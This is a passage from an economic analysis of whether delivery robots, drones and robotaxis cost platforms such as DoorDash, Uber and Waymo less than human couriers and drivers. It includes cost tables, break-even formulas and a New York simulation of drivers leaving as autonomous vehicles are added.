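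| Load it | No | Partly, a winch picks up the packed order | Restaurant staff, or a courier |
| Travel to the customer | Yes, best under 4 miles | Yes, in suitable weather | A courier |
| Find the door | To a house, but not up to a flat | To an open spot such as a yard | A courier, or the customer walks out |
| Hand the order over | Unlocks through the app | Lowers it by winch | The customer takes it |
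| Handle errors | Mostly no | Mostly no | Field staff, support staff or a courier |

The machines do the travelling, which takes most of a courier's time. Suppose a delivery takes 25 minutes: seven to reach the restaurant, four waiting, two collecting and checking the bag, nine driving to the customer and three getting to the door. Dot would do the driving and waiting, which take 20 minutes. A restaurant employee would spend two minutes on the bag, and the customer would spend some of the last three walking out to the robot, unpaid. DoorDash would then need no courier at all, so couriers' jobs are at risk even though Dot cannot do half the tasks in the table.

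Anna Powell, who handles government relations for DoorDash, told the Salt Lake City meeting that Dot would take orders that Dashers normally turn down. This would fill gaps in service, but couriers often turn orders down because the pay is too low. DoorDash can then raise the offer until someone accepts or, where it has a Dot, send the robot, which can't decline. Couriers could therefore lose bargaining power even if Dot took only orders they didn't want at the original price.

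DoorDash has partly automated the checking of orders. Drones have strict weight limits, and DoorDash did not know what its orders weighed, so it designed a scale for restaurants and has shipped more than 20,000. The scales also flag bags that are too light, and Tang says missing items fell by 40% at participating restaurants. A scale can detect a missing burger, but not a chicken burger packed in place of a beef one.

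The last few yards of a delivery are hard for both machines. Journalist Del Rey (2025) reports that chief executive Tony Xu wants to master the last 100 feet. DoorDash concedes that its machines can't climb the stairs of apartment buildings or carry large orders. Tang says the company has no good answer yet for places as dense as New York, but adds that most of its business is in the suburbs. Apartment buildings therefore protect couriers' jobs much better in Manhattan than in Mesa.

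DoorDash usually needs a person when a delivery by machine goes wrong. Klebanov (2025) reported that Dot had no remote controls at its launch, so staff had to travel to any robot in trouble. In bad weather, DoorDash's software passes a drone's order to a courier, a Dot or a partner on the ground, according to The Drone Girl's *DoorDash Air has an airline license* (2026). This backup is cheap as long as couriers wait nearby without pay. If drones took so many orders that couriers stopped logging on, DoorDash would have to pay people to stand by.

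### Paying a courier to load a robot

In July 2026 Devena Bybee, a courier in Mesa, took a job in the DoorDash app to load an order into a Dot. She drove about two miles to a restaurant, collected the order, put it into the Dot in the car park and photographed each step. The job took about five minutes and paid roughly $5. *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots* (Gil, 2026) retells her account from Business Insider, along with a Facebook post by a courier in Scottsdale who earned $5 for the same task after driving a quarter of a mile.

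DoorDash told Business Insider that this was a "limited pilot" to help restaurants at busy times and give couriers extra ways to earn. Bybee had expected restaurant staff to load the robot and doubted the arrangement was efficient, according to Ifeng's *美外卖平台DoorDash让骑手给配送机器人“装货”，5分钟支付5美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Her doubt was reasonable, because she had already driven to the restaurant and picked up the food. Dot is best suited to trips under four miles, so the robot probably saved her only a short drive and the walk to a door.

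Five dollars for five minutes is $60 an hour only if the five minutes include the drive. If they don't, and the two miles took Bybee six minutes, she earned about $27 an hour before fuel, and less if she also had to drive back to a busier area.

For DoorDash, $5 a load is expensive. Rijo calculates that its revenue per order, which is roughly what it keeps after paying restaurants and couriers, was $4.65 in the third quarter of 2026. But a robot saves the courier's pay, so that pay is the fairer comparison. American couriers earned nearly $20 billion in 2025, including tips. At that year's third-quarter rate, DoorDash was handling about 3.1 billion orders a year worldwide, so American couriers earned at least about $6 per order. When Dot makes the delivery, DoorDash refunds the customer's tip, so the company saves only its own part of the courier's pay.

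The saving on an average robot order is then:

Saving = B − R − s × L

Suppose DoorDash would otherwise pay a courier $4.30 per order before the tip, a figure that would be about right if tips were a third of couriers' earnings. If it paid couriers $5 to load each robot order, it would lose 70 cents an order even if the robot cost nothing to run. If couriers loaded only half the robot orders, DoorDash would save money as long as the robot cost less than $1.80 an order to run. If they loaded one in ten, the robot would have to cost less than $3.80.

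DoorDash could hardly make $5 payments to contractors its normal way of loading robots, but it could use them for the busiest hours or while it works out something better. A worker paid $20 an hour to load a robot every five minutes at a busy restaurant would cost $1.67 an order. If restaurant staff do it in a minute, it costs the restaurant perhaps 30 cents. Robert Bruno, a professor of labour relations at the University of Illinois, told Business Insider that some restaurants might find it cheaper to leave the task to DoorDash's contractors. That may be true as long as DoorDash pays the $5.

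Ifeng also reports that Xu had earlier called the handover between restaurant and robot one of the main challenges of automated delivery, which is consistent with the pilot. The pilot was probably small, and the public evidence for it is two couriers' accounts and a company statement. It doesn't show that robots will always need paid loaders, and DoorDash has said it is developing several loading systems for its drone.

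### "Essential" couriers and the money for machines

DoorDash has said for almost a decade that robots won't replace its couriers. When it put six small robots on California streets in March 2017, it said that it would not phase out couriers and that robots suited small orders over short distances (Fortune, 2017). The company has kept that promise so far, but its robots have never made enough deliveries to test it.

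The promise has also varied a little in strength. At Dot's launch, DoorDash said Dashers would "continue to complete the vast majority" of deliveries and remain essential. In July 2026 it used "vast majority" again, but to describe the share Dashers were delivering at the time. The spokesperson who answered Business Insider about the loading pilot promised only "the majority of deliveries even as our autonomous technology scales". The omission of "vast" from one press statement is weak evidence of a change of plan, but a majority could be as little as 51%, which would leave couriers a far smaller share of the work than they have now.

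DoorDash's accounts of its two machines are also hard to reconcile. It says drones will take trips of three to five miles and leave couriers the shorter ones they often favour. Dot is for trips under four miles, and DoorDash says it will free couriers for "high-value orders that require human judgment and care". But the short trips that drones would leave to couriers are the ones Dot is best at. If both machines succeed, couriers would keep large orders, deliveries to flats and in dense cities, and whatever the machines couldn't handle that day. Some of that work pays well, but there may not be enough of it for 8 million American Dashers.

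Growth in orders could make up for some of the work couriers lose to machines. DoorDash reports that orders rose by roughly 30% at "some participating locations" in its partners' drone pilots, and that the increase lasted for the nine weeks it measured. If orders rose by 30% everywhere, machines could take 23% of them before couriers' hours fell. However, DoorDash gives this figure for only some of the locations, and some of the extra orders may otherwise have gone to nearby restaurants without drones.

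DoorDash is investing heavily, but its published totals don't separate robots from other projects. The company spent $355 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier, and planned to spend several hundred million dollars more in 2026 than in 2025 on new initiatives and product development, Newsday reported. That money also pays for features such as restaurant reservations. Even if $500 million of it went to robots, that would equal only 2.5% of what American couriers earned in 2025. DoorDash can therefore afford to develop the machines before deciding how many couriers it wants in ten years.

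DoorDash is spending far more on businesses that rely on people than on machines. It bought the British delivery company Deliveroo for £2.8 billion in 2025. In October 2026 it agreed to buy Instacart, whose gig workers pick groceries off supermarket shelves, and was arranging a loan of up to $13 billion for the purchase. Like Uber's purchase of Delivery Hero, these deals suggest that the buyer doesn't expect to do without gig workers soon. They would also give DoorDash's robots many more orders to carry.

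Xu said in September 2025 that eight years of investment had brought the company to "maybe the first inning of commercial progress" (a baseball game has nine). He gave no timeline, according to Fortune (2025). Tang said when DoorDash presented Dot that automation "only matters when it can scale in the real world", Restaurant Dive reported. A fleet that delivered only the orders couriers refused might be too small to satisfy him, though even a tenth of DoorDash's 10.8 million daily orders would be a big business.

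DoorDash's dispatch software may be a better guide to its plans than its statements are. The company says this software, the Autonomous Delivery Platform, assigns each order to a courier, robot or drone based on speed, cost, location and the customer's experience. DoorDash's engineers describe this as balancing many objectives at once, but the company has not published how much weight each one gets. Because cost is one of them, the software will presumably send more orders to robots as robots get cheaper, unless DoorDash adds a rule favouring couriers. No executive would have to decide to replace anyone. DoorDash also runs its own robot, Dot, so it has the same reason to send the machine first that Uber would have if it owned its robotaxis.

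### Filming chores for robots

In March 2026 DoorDash launched an app called Tasks, which pays couriers in some markets for digital jobs. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026) lists jobs such as filming oneself loading a dishwasher, washing dishes by hand or folding clothes, and recording an unscripted conversation in Spanish. DoorDash and its partners use the recordings to improve their AI and robotics models.

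DoorDash does pay couriers to help develop robots, but the tasks Bloomberg describes are household chores, not deliveries. Bloomberg also reports that DoorDash will use the footage to "evaluate" models, which can mean testing a finished model rather than training a new one. Footage of dishwashing would be most useful to companies building household robots. It could still help DoorDash in the longer run, because a robot that can pick a wet plate out of a sink is closer to being able to pick a paper bag off a counter, which Dot can't do. In January 2026 Milan Kovac, who had led work on Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, joined DoorDash's board, according to DoorDash. The company has not announced a humanoid courier.

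Couriers' ordinary work has contributed more directly to Dot, for no extra pay. Tang said at the launch that DoorDash had analyzed billions of deliveries to decide the robot's size, speed and sensors. Rushkoff's accusation about research and development applies better to those deliveries than to the filmed chores, because DoorDash paid the couriers to carry food and also got data from their work.

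### Uber Eats and its partners

Uber doesn't build its own delivery machines. It spun out the pavement-robot company Serve Robotics in 2021 and backed it for years, then sold its remaining stake in August 2026 after the two disagreed about how to deploy the robots. Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn’t Want* (2026) reports that Serve had more than 2,000 robots at the time and was expanding with DoorDash in Washington, DC, and San Jose. Pavement robots from another company, Coco, were also working in Washington that month, taking food orders that drivers didn't want, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). DoorDash says Dot is meant for such orders too.

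Uber's drone target is much more ambitious than anything it has said about pavement robots. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, reports that Uber and the drone company Zipline want to make one million deliveries a day by the end of 2029. When the digest came out, Wing, one of the largest drone operators, had reported a little over one million commercial deliveries in total. The target would equal about 2% of the 43 million trips and deliveries that Uber now arranges each day, and a larger share of the deliveries alone.

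Drone companies have missed such dates before. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted in 2013 that its drones could be delivering within four to five years, but Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 they were flying from 11 locations. Amazon then announced that it would serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, so the industry may finally be growing quickly. If Uber and Zipline reach a million flights a day, someone will have to get a million bags to the drones. That work would fill more than 10,000 eight-hour shifts a day at Bybee's five minutes a bag, or about 2,000 at one minute a bag.

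## Does a machine cost a platform less than a human driver?

Uber's drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about 43% of its $58.0 billion in gross bookings. The share was similar in 2025, when Uber paid out $85.4 billion on gross bookings of $193.4 billion, according to the financial news site AllMind AI. Drivers get a larger share of a ride's fare, because gross bookings also include freight and the price of meals, most of which goes to restaurants. On the $20 ride described earlier, the driver got about $14, or 70%.

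Sums this large have led to some very optimistic estimates. AllMind AI reports the argument that removing the $85.4 billion could create an opportunity worth trillions of dollars. Sacra's investor research paper *Booking.com of robotaxi* estimates that Uber could keep about 60% of its revenue after the direct costs of the service (its gross margin) if robotaxis replaced drivers. S&P Global (2026) is more cautious. It expects a platform that owns its robotaxis to stop spending a large share of ride revenue on drivers, but only after investing heavily in cars. A platform that uses human drivers can grow by signing up more of them.

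The $14 also pays for more than driving, so a platform that removes the driver doesn't save all of it.

### What drivers bring with them

In the long run, Uber has to pay drivers enough to cover the costs of their cars, or they would quit. But the driver puts up the money for the car and takes the loss if the work runs out.

*Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a paper on combining buses and taxis in one network, estimates that a taxi company would pay $1.39 a mile in wages, from an hourly wage of $16.67 spread over 12 miles, and $0.82 a mile to own and run a new car. The car is therefore 37% of the total. If the driver's $14 divides in roughly the same way, about $5.20 is for the car and $8.80 is for the driver's time. A robotaxi saves the $8.80, but somebody still has to provide a car, and a robotaxi costs much more than the car it replaces.

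The $0.82 is probably too high for many Uber drivers, whose older cars lose value more slowly. Some drivers would own a car anyway for shopping and school runs, so their Uber earnings have to cover only part of its cost. A robotaxi has no personal use, so its fares have to cover the full cost.

Drivers can easily overlook depreciation, the value a car loses as it ages and covers more miles. They pay for fuel every week but may only notice depreciation when they sell the car. Drivers who underestimate it will accept lower pay than they otherwise would, which benefits the platform. A company with a fleet of robotaxis, however, has to record depreciation in its accounts.

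Drivers also supply their waiting time. Gig workers earned an average of $17.06 an hour in 2025, according to figures from the earnings app Solo in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for drivers. At that rate, a 20-minute wait would cost a platform $5.69 if it had to pay for the time, as some minimum pay rules require.

### A robotaxi's costs, one by one

Operators keep most of their costs per vehicle private, so the public figures are outsiders' estimates. Live in the Future, a small website, lists the costs of three cars item by item. It assumes that each car drives 120 miles a day and loses all its value in four years, the period Bank of America used in its analysis. The website has no inside data, but its list is detailed enough to check. The last two rows of this table add up its figures and divide them by the miles driven.

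| Cost per year | Tesla Model Y | Waymo's newer Ojai | Waymo's older Jaguar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $11,250 | $25,000 | $43,750 |
| Insurance | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Maintenance | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Operations and cleaning | $3,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Remote assistance | $0 | $1,867 | $1,867 |
| Charging | $1,825 | $1,825 | $1,825 |
| Total | $27,075 | $45,692 | $65,442 |
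| Total per mile | $0.62 | $1.04 | $1.49 |

**Vehicle and sensors.** Waymo's Jaguar carries 29 cameras, six radar units and five lidars, which measure distance with lasers. Live in the Future estimates that the whole vehicle costs $150,000 to $200,000. Tesla uses only cameras, and its car costs about $45,000. Depreciation on Waymo's Ojai is 57 cents a mile. Goldman Sachs estimates well below that for American robotaxis, at 35 cents in 2025 and 14 cents by 2035. Its 2025 figure may be lower because it assumed cheaper cars or more miles.

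The estimates differ most on insurance. Goldman put it at around 50 cents a mile in 2025, falling to 23 cents by 2040, according to Fortune (2025). At 120 miles a day, 50 cents a mile is $21,900 a year, nearly three times the website's $8,000. One reason to expect the cost to fall is that the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven ones, though Waymo commissioned the study.

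**Remote assistance.** A driverless car sometimes stops because its software can't work out what to do, and a person in a control room has to help. The $1,867 a year comes to about $5 a day, which buys 15 minutes of somebody's time at $20 an hour. That is plausible for a car that rarely gets stuck, but the zero for Tesla looks too low.

The saving is much smaller if a person has to ride along. Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday* estimates that a Tesla robotaxi costs 28 cents a mile without a safety monitor and 74 cents with one. The 46-cent difference seems low, since it is a third of the $1.39 a mile that the transit paper uses for a taxi driver's wages.

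**Cleaning, maintenance and charging.** Drivers can wipe up a spill between trips, but a robotaxi has to go to a depot or wait for a cleaner. Charging costs only about 4 cents a mile. In an older, undated analysis, *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey expected high maintenance costs in the early years because the sensors need regular checks and recalibration.

Live in the Future's table has no line for depots. Uber notes in its policy paper that large fleets need charging equipment, storage and maintenance sites. A depot on cheap land far from customers saves rent but adds miles driven empty.

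**Empty miles** are those a car drives without a passenger, on the way to a pickup or a charger or between ride requests. Uber usually pays a driver nothing extra for them. A robotaxi's owner pays for electricity, wear and probably insurance for every empty mile.

**Overheads.** McKinsey expected the largest share of a robotaxi's costs to come from running the service, which includes payments, the app, customer support, marketing and legal work. Uber already pays for most of this on human-driven trips, so robotaxis would add less to its overheads than to those of a company building a new app. The table also leaves out the years of research spending that the developer of the driving software has to recover.

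### How many trips a robotaxi needs

Much of a robotaxi's cost is the same whether it makes one trip a day or thirty. Its average cost per trip is:

C = F/n + v × (p + e)

F is the fixed cost per day, n the number of paid trips per day, v the running cost per mile, p the paid miles per trip and e the empty miles per trip.

Live in the Future's figures show how much the first term matters. Its article on the car with no steering wheel gives a cost of 64 cents a mile for Waymo's newer vehicle, but its table implies $1.04. The website may have assumed busier cars in the article, since the annual cost in the table works out to 64 cents a mile for a car that drives 196 miles a day.

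At the $100,000 that the table implies, an Ojai has fixed costs of $31,867 a year, or about $87 a day, for depreciation, remote assistance and cleaning. Charging and maintenance add 13 cents a mile, and insurance adds 50 cents by Goldman's estimate, which makes the running cost 63 cents a mile. If the average trip has 5 paid miles and 2.5 empty ones, its running cost is $4.73. At 18 trips a day, the fixed costs add $4.85 per trip, for a total of $9.58.

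The human driver's cost to Uber can come from its average price in the San Francisco Bay Area, which was $17.47 around the end of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy. If Uber kept its usual 29.9%, the driver got $12.25. The two costs are equal when:

n = F / (12.25 − v × (p + e)) = 87 / (12.25 − 4.73) = 11.6

A robotaxi would therefore need 12 trips a day to match the driver.

Waymo's cars already do more than that. Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, an American think tank, give Waymo's daily rides in June 2025 and the approximate size of its fleets that year. Dividing rides by cars gives about 17 trips per car a day in Los Angeles, 18 in San Francisco, 23 in Phoenix and 36 in Austin. Some of the fleet counts are from August, so trips per car in June may have been a little higher. Lyft paid for the research, though the Eno Center kept editorial control. Sacra's more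 recent figures of about 500,000 rides a week and 4,000 cars give about 18 trips per car a day.

Waymo's cars in Austin take bookings through Uber. Uber says that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta make 30% more trips a day than cars on robotaxi-only platforms, Axios reports. Uber has an interest in that comparison because it wants robotaxi companies to join its app. Austin also had only about 100 Waymo cars. A small fleet in a big market can stay busy on the best trips, so the 30% advantage might shrink if Waymo had a thousand cars there.

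At 18 trips a day, the robotaxi in the example saves $2.67 a trip, or $48 a day, but the estimate leaves out interest, depot space and the driving software. Interest at 8% on a $100,000 car would average about $11 a day over four years, leaving $37 a day to cover the other two.

Depots make the result depend heavily on fleet size. If a depot cost $2 million a year to staff and run, it would add $55 a day to the cost of each car in a fleet of 100, eliminating the saving, but only $5.50 in a fleet of 1,000. McKinsey made a similar point about the whole business, estimating that companies operating at scale could charge a sixth to an eighth of what small rivals would have to charge if they built everything themselves.

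Two assumptions about human drivers could also be quite wrong. The 29.9% is a worldwide average for rides, and California's high insurance costs may leave drivers there with less than the example assumes. If the driver got $10, the robotaxi would need 17 trips a day. The example also counts insurance for the robotaxi but not for the driver, although Uber pays for insurance on human-driven trips out of its own share. If insurance cost the same per trip for both, the robotaxi would need 8 trips a day.

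### Cheaper cars and fewer empty miles

The next table changes the price of the car and the number of empty miles per trip and keeps the other assumptions. Each cell shows the fewest daily trips at which the robotaxi costs no more than the driver's $12.25. The $75,000 price is in the middle of the range Khosrowshahi expects for Uber's Lucids.

| Price of the car | 1 empty mile | 2.5 empty miles | 5 empty miles |
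|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| $75,000 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| $100,000 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| $175,000 | 17 | 19 | 24 |

A robotaxi that makes 18 trips a day and is bought for $175,000, roughly the price of Waymo's older Jaguar, costs slightly more than a human driver even before depots and software. At $75,000, it costs well below a driver, which leaves money for those expenses. Much of the case for robotaxis therefore depends on cheaper hardware, which is probably what companies can improve most predictably.

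How far a robotaxi drives empty depends more on the city. In thinly populated areas, it has to travel further between passengers. McKinsey estimated that the cost per mile could differ by about 50% between a dense city such as Philadelphia and a car-dependent one such as Indianapolis. The same robotaxi could cost a platform less than a human driver downtown and more in the suburbs.

Truslow and Higgins also cite Californian data from 2019 and 2020, when Uber drivers averaged 15 trips a day and Lyft drivers 17, in four to five hours of work. A Waymo car in San Francisco was making about 18 in a whole day. These figures are compatible with Uber's estimate that one AV does the work of four drivers in California, because most drivers don't work every day. A robotaxi that makes 18 trips a day makes 126 a week, and a quarter of that is about two days' work for a driver who makes 15 trips a day.

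The robotaxi is idle for many of those hours, but its fixed cost of $87 a day is only $3.64 an hour, about a fifth of what the average gig worker earned. If platforms had to pay drivers to wait, robotaxis would compare far better on cost, because demand has peaks and drivers spend a lot of time waiting.

A conventional taxi company would have more to gain from robotaxis than Uber does. At the transit paper's $2.21 a mile, it would spend $16.58 on wages and the car for the example trip, while Uber pays its driver $12.25. The difference may arise because Uber's drivers have older cars, drive on faster roads, or earn less than $16.67 an hour after costs. Contract work already gives Uber cheap rides, so a machine has to cost less than Uber pays these drivers.

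Once a company has bought a robotaxi, it pays most of the $87 a day whether or not the car moves. One more trip then costs $4.73, compared with $12.25 for a driver, so the owner gains from any trip that brings in more than $4.73. Uber similarly warns in its policy paper that AVs could stay on the road as long as their operating costs are covered, even if that means more empty cruising. A platform would therefore still have an incentive to send its own robotaxis first, even if buying them had been a mistake.

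### The forecasts

Goldman Sachs earlier put a robotaxi's driving costs at $3.13 a mile and said they might fall below $1 by 2030 and to 58 cents by 2040. Its newer forecast is that costs in the United States will fall below $1 by 2035, five years later than before, though the two analyses may not count exactly the same things. Between the two analyses, Goldman raised its forecast for the American robotaxi market in 2030 from $7 billion to $19 billion, so it evidently thinks the business can grow quickly before robotaxis become cheap to run.

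Goldman expects gross margins of 30% to 50% for a company that both builds and operates its robotaxis. At a cost of $1 a mile, those margins imply prices of $1.43 to $2.00 a mile, compared with the transit paper's figure of $2.21 for a driver and car alone. If Goldman is right, passengers would pay less than the cost of a human driver and car, and the company would still make money. But Uber would have to share that margin with the partners whose cars and software it uses.

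Sacra's 60% margin for Uber needs very favourable conditions. At the Bay Area fare of $17.47, a trip would have to cost about $7. In the example, a $75,000 car would have to make 30 trips a day to bring the cost that low, even if depots and software were free. Khosrowshahi says some of Uber's robotaxis are that busy, but the average across a large fleet would probably be lower.

McKinsey expected that by 2030 a private robotaxi trip in some places would cost as little as 40% to 50% of the cost of a human-driven one, though it acknowledged that early robotaxis would cost more than drivers. McKinsey advises carmakers and transport companies, and Goldman sells services to companies and investors, so both have a commercial interest in a large robotaxi market. Their forecasts may still be right, but neither firm loses much if the savings arrive late.

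### What passengers pay

Lower costs have not yet led to lower fares at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator. The Rideshare Guy published the following average Bay Area fares from Obi, an app that compares ride prices. Obi collected the data in late 2025, according to the consumer site ThePricer.

| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
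| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo was 12.7% more expensive than Uber and 27.3% more expensive than Lyft. Its average price had fallen 3.6% since April 2025, while Uber's had risen 12% and Lyft's 7%. The gap between Waymo and Uber shrank from about $4.80 to $2.20, but nearly three quarters of that change came from Uber's higher prices, so it is poor evidence that robotaxis were becoming cheap.

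Tesla's fare is weak evidence of what a driverless ride costs, because its Bay Area cars had employees behind the wheel. Truslow and Higgins suggest that Tesla may be subsidising the service while it tests the market. The fare may also be low partly to make up for a 15-minute wait.

Fares in other cities differ widely too. ThePricer reports that Tesla charged $3 plus $1.40 a mile in Austin in March 2026, and that Waymo charged $9.49 plus $1.23 a mile and 45 cents a minute in Las Vegas. At those rates, a five-mile trip of 15 minutes would cost $10.00 with Tesla and $22.39 with Waymo, before any other charges. Because the cities and services differ, the comparison mostly shows how far apart the companies' pricing strategies are.

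A ride's fare can differ from what it costs the company to provide. Waymo may charge more than Uber because some passengers prefer to ride without a driver, or it may charge less than its full costs to win customers. In San Francisco, Truslow and Higgins found that Waymo's rides were cheaper than human-driven ones early in the morning, especially on Fridays and Sundays, and more expensive during the day at weekends. A company with a fixed fleet might price this way because it pays for its cars all night, so even a cheap trip at 4 a.m. is worth providing.

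Uber's policy paper predicts that lower operating costs could eventually make rides more affordable, but adds that "this is not yet true today". The remark is about affordability, and Uber doesn't disclose what a robotaxi trip costs it. But with so much money committed to autonomous vehicles, Uber would have good reason to advertise a saving if it had one. The remark also fits the example above, in which a robotaxi can cost less than a driver when only the car and its operation are counted, but may cost more once a small fleet's depots and software are included.

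Human-driven rides are getting cheaper in some of the same cities. Uber told investors in August 2026 that Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the American markets where its prices had fallen most, and that it was using savings on insurance to lower fares. The Bay Area comparison from late 2025 may therefore make Waymo's prices look more competitive than they now are. Uber expects a change in California's insurance law to bring further savings from 2027, which would leave robotaxis there competing with even lower fares.

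## Why might a platform keep human drivers even when robots are cheaper?

A robotaxi that makes 18 trips a day can cost a platform less than a driver, at least before counting depots and software, but that comparison averages over the whole day. Demand rises and falls, and a robotaxi bought for the Friday evening rush may stand idle for most of the week. A driver who works only on Friday evenings costs the platform nothing the rest of the time.

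### Robots all day, people at the peak

Suppose a robot costs F dollars a day whether or not anyone uses it, plus v dollars for each hour it works. A driver costs w dollars an hour, but only for hours worked. For t hours of work a day, the robot costs F + v × t and the driver costs w × t, so the robot is cheaper when:

t > F / (w − v)

In an invented example, a robot costs $160 a day plus $10 for each hour it works, and a driver costs $30 an hour, so a robot is cheaper only if it works more than 8 hours a day. The city needs 100 cars for 24 hours a day, another 100 for 10 hours and another 200 for 3 hours at the peak. Robots are cheaper for the first two groups. For the third, a robot would cost $190 a day and a driver $90, so the platform uses people. They work 600 of the city's 4,000 vehicle-hours, or 15%, but drive half the cars on the road at the peak.

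If F falls to $50, the threshold drops to 2.5 hours. Robots then become cheaper even for the 3-hour peak, and no human work remains. The platform's total costs per day are:

| Fleet | F = $160 | F = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| People only | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 200 robots, with people at the peak | $84,000 | $62,000 |
| 400 robots, no people | $104,000 | $60,000 |

Both values of F are realistic. On the cost assumptions used earlier for robotaxis, with interest at 8%, a $175,000 car has fixed costs of about $158 a day and a $45,000 car about $55, again before depots and software. Peak demand may therefore protect drivers only as long as robotaxis stay expensive. But in the last column, replacing the remaining drivers saves the platform only $2,000 a day, or about 3%, and a manager might well keep them in case something goes wrong with the robots.

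Several economic models reach similar conclusions with fewer invented numbers. In *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (2019), a profit-maximising platform uses only human drivers, only AVs or a mixture, depending on how the costs compare. For some networks a mixture is never the best choice, so the platform would switch directly from using only human drivers to using only AVs.

In *Shared Roadways*, the report Lyft paid for, Truslow and Higgins expect human drivers and robotaxis to share the market for a long time. They compare robotaxis to cash machines and supermarket self-checkouts, which took over simple transactions but left people to handle complicated ones and help at busy times. They also discuss satellite navigation, which replaced older methods once receivers became small and cheap in the late 1990s. The cash machine comparison fits a robotaxi with fixed costs of $160 a day,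 but satellite navigation may be the better guide if those costs fall to $50.

Uber also expects the mix of human drivers and robotaxis to change. According to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis*, the company described three phases to investors in early 2026. Robotaxis would first provide a baseline supply in major cities, then spread through dense urban centres, and in the long run could provide most rides in some cities.

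### Covering the peak without drivers

A platform could also deal with busy hours by giving its robots other work when few people want rides. Axios reports that Uber can switch robotaxis to food delivery in slow periods. In the example, five hours of delivery work a day would bring a peak-only robot up to the 8-hour threshold. That much work may be hard to find, because people order most meals at lunch and dinner, and dinner orders overlap with evening demand for rides.

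A company with only robotaxis could also raise fares at rush hour until fewer people want to travel. When Uber raises fares, the higher pay brings out more drivers, but a robotaxi company has a fixed number of cars. Truslow and Higgins found that Waymo's fares in San Francisco nevertheless rise more than Uber's or Lyft's between 7 and 9 a.m. and between 4 and 6 p.m. They interpret this as a way to make up for cars standing idle at other times. A driverless-only network may therefore leave some peak demand unserved and still do well.

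Privately owned self-driving cars could be a bigger threat to drivers. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) models a market in which people rent out their self-driving cars when they don't need them. Americans spend an average of 58.6 minutes a day travelling by vehicle, so most cars are unused for most of the day. Tesla has announced that it wants customers to be able to add their cars to its robotaxi network. Because the owners would already have paid for the cars, a platform could pay for a car only when it carried a passenger, as it does with a driver today. Drivers would then no longer be the platform's only source of flexible supply.

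Owners would sometimes need their cars when the platform does, though, such as during rush hour if they commute by car. In Li and Zardini's model, owners also weigh the risk that their car won't come back in time. Private AVs would probably be more useful to a platform on a Saturday night than on a Monday morning. Nobody can yet buy an AV that can do this work.

### Drivers can leave faster than robots arrive

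The peak-demand argument depends on 200 drivers turning up for three hours a day and then going home, which may be optimistic. If robots take the airport runs and the busy downtown trips, drivers wait longer between jobs and some quit. The platform still needs drivers but no longer offers them enough work to stay.

Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin have studied this in most detail. Gao (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Human-Technology Interaction*, a doctoral thesis, gives a full account of their model. Drivers join or leave until their average earnings match what they could make elsewhere:

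N = s × R / r

N is the number of drivers on the road, s the share of the fare they keep, R the total fares per hour from human-driven trips, and r what a driver could earn per hour doing something else. For New York, the researchers set s at 75% and r at $33, so each driver has to bring in $44 an hour in fares to earn that much. Before it had any robots, the simulated platform charged roughly $75 for each hour with a passenger. At that price, a driver has to be carrying a passenger 59% of the time.

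Suppose a platform offers trips to robots first, so that each robot is busy 90% of the time. Each one brings in $67.50 an hour, which would have supported about one and a half drivers. If total fares don't change, 100 robots displace about 150 drivers. The smaller fleet can still carry the same number of passengers, but fewer cars are free at any moment, so people are more likely to wait a long time or fail to get a ride.

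Gao describes three stages in a simplified city with one neighbourhood. In the first, the platform has few robots and sends them trips first, so drivers leave in large numbers and service gets worse. The second begins when the lost trips cost the platform more than it gains from favouring robots. This is the only stage in which it tries to keep drivers, and it does so by sending them more trips. Each additional robot then replaces exactly one driver, and service stops getting worse. In the third stage, all the drivers have gone, so each new robot adds to the total supply and service improves again.

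### The New York simulation

Castro, Gao and Martin then tested the idea on 1.1 million trips that New Yorkers took with Uber, Lyft and Via in January 2020. Each simulated customer chose between the nearest AV, the nearest human driver and giving up, based on the price and the wait. The platform set prices to maximise its profit and could offer discounts that kept AVs in Manhattan. The researchers chose how many AVs to add and calculated how many drivers would stay.

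UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*, a summary from the business school where Castro teaches, reports that 13,000 human drivers alone served 93% of requests, while 9,000 AVs alone served 84%. With only AVs, service fell by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, Staten Island. The average wait grew by about a minute in Times Square but by 20 minutes in some outlying areas.

The thesis version shows a larger drop in the share of requests served. With 14,000 drivers, the platform served 90.2% of requests, but with 8,000 AVs and almost no drivers it served 68.7%. The share fell from 99% to about 91% in Times Square and from 89% to about 57% in Central Harlem. Average waits across the city rose from 1.3 minutes to 3.2, much less than the worst increases in the UCLA summary. Outlying areas lose the most in both versions, but the sizes of the effects clearly depend on how the researchers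 set up the simulation.

In both versions, each AV served roughly 30% more requests than each human-driven car had. Service got worse because the city had far fewer cars, not because the AVs were slow or unreliable.

In the basic simulation, passengers have no preference between AVs and human drivers, and an AV costs nothing to run once the platform has bought it. Gao changed these assumptions one at a time. Dollar amounts in this table are per hour of travel.

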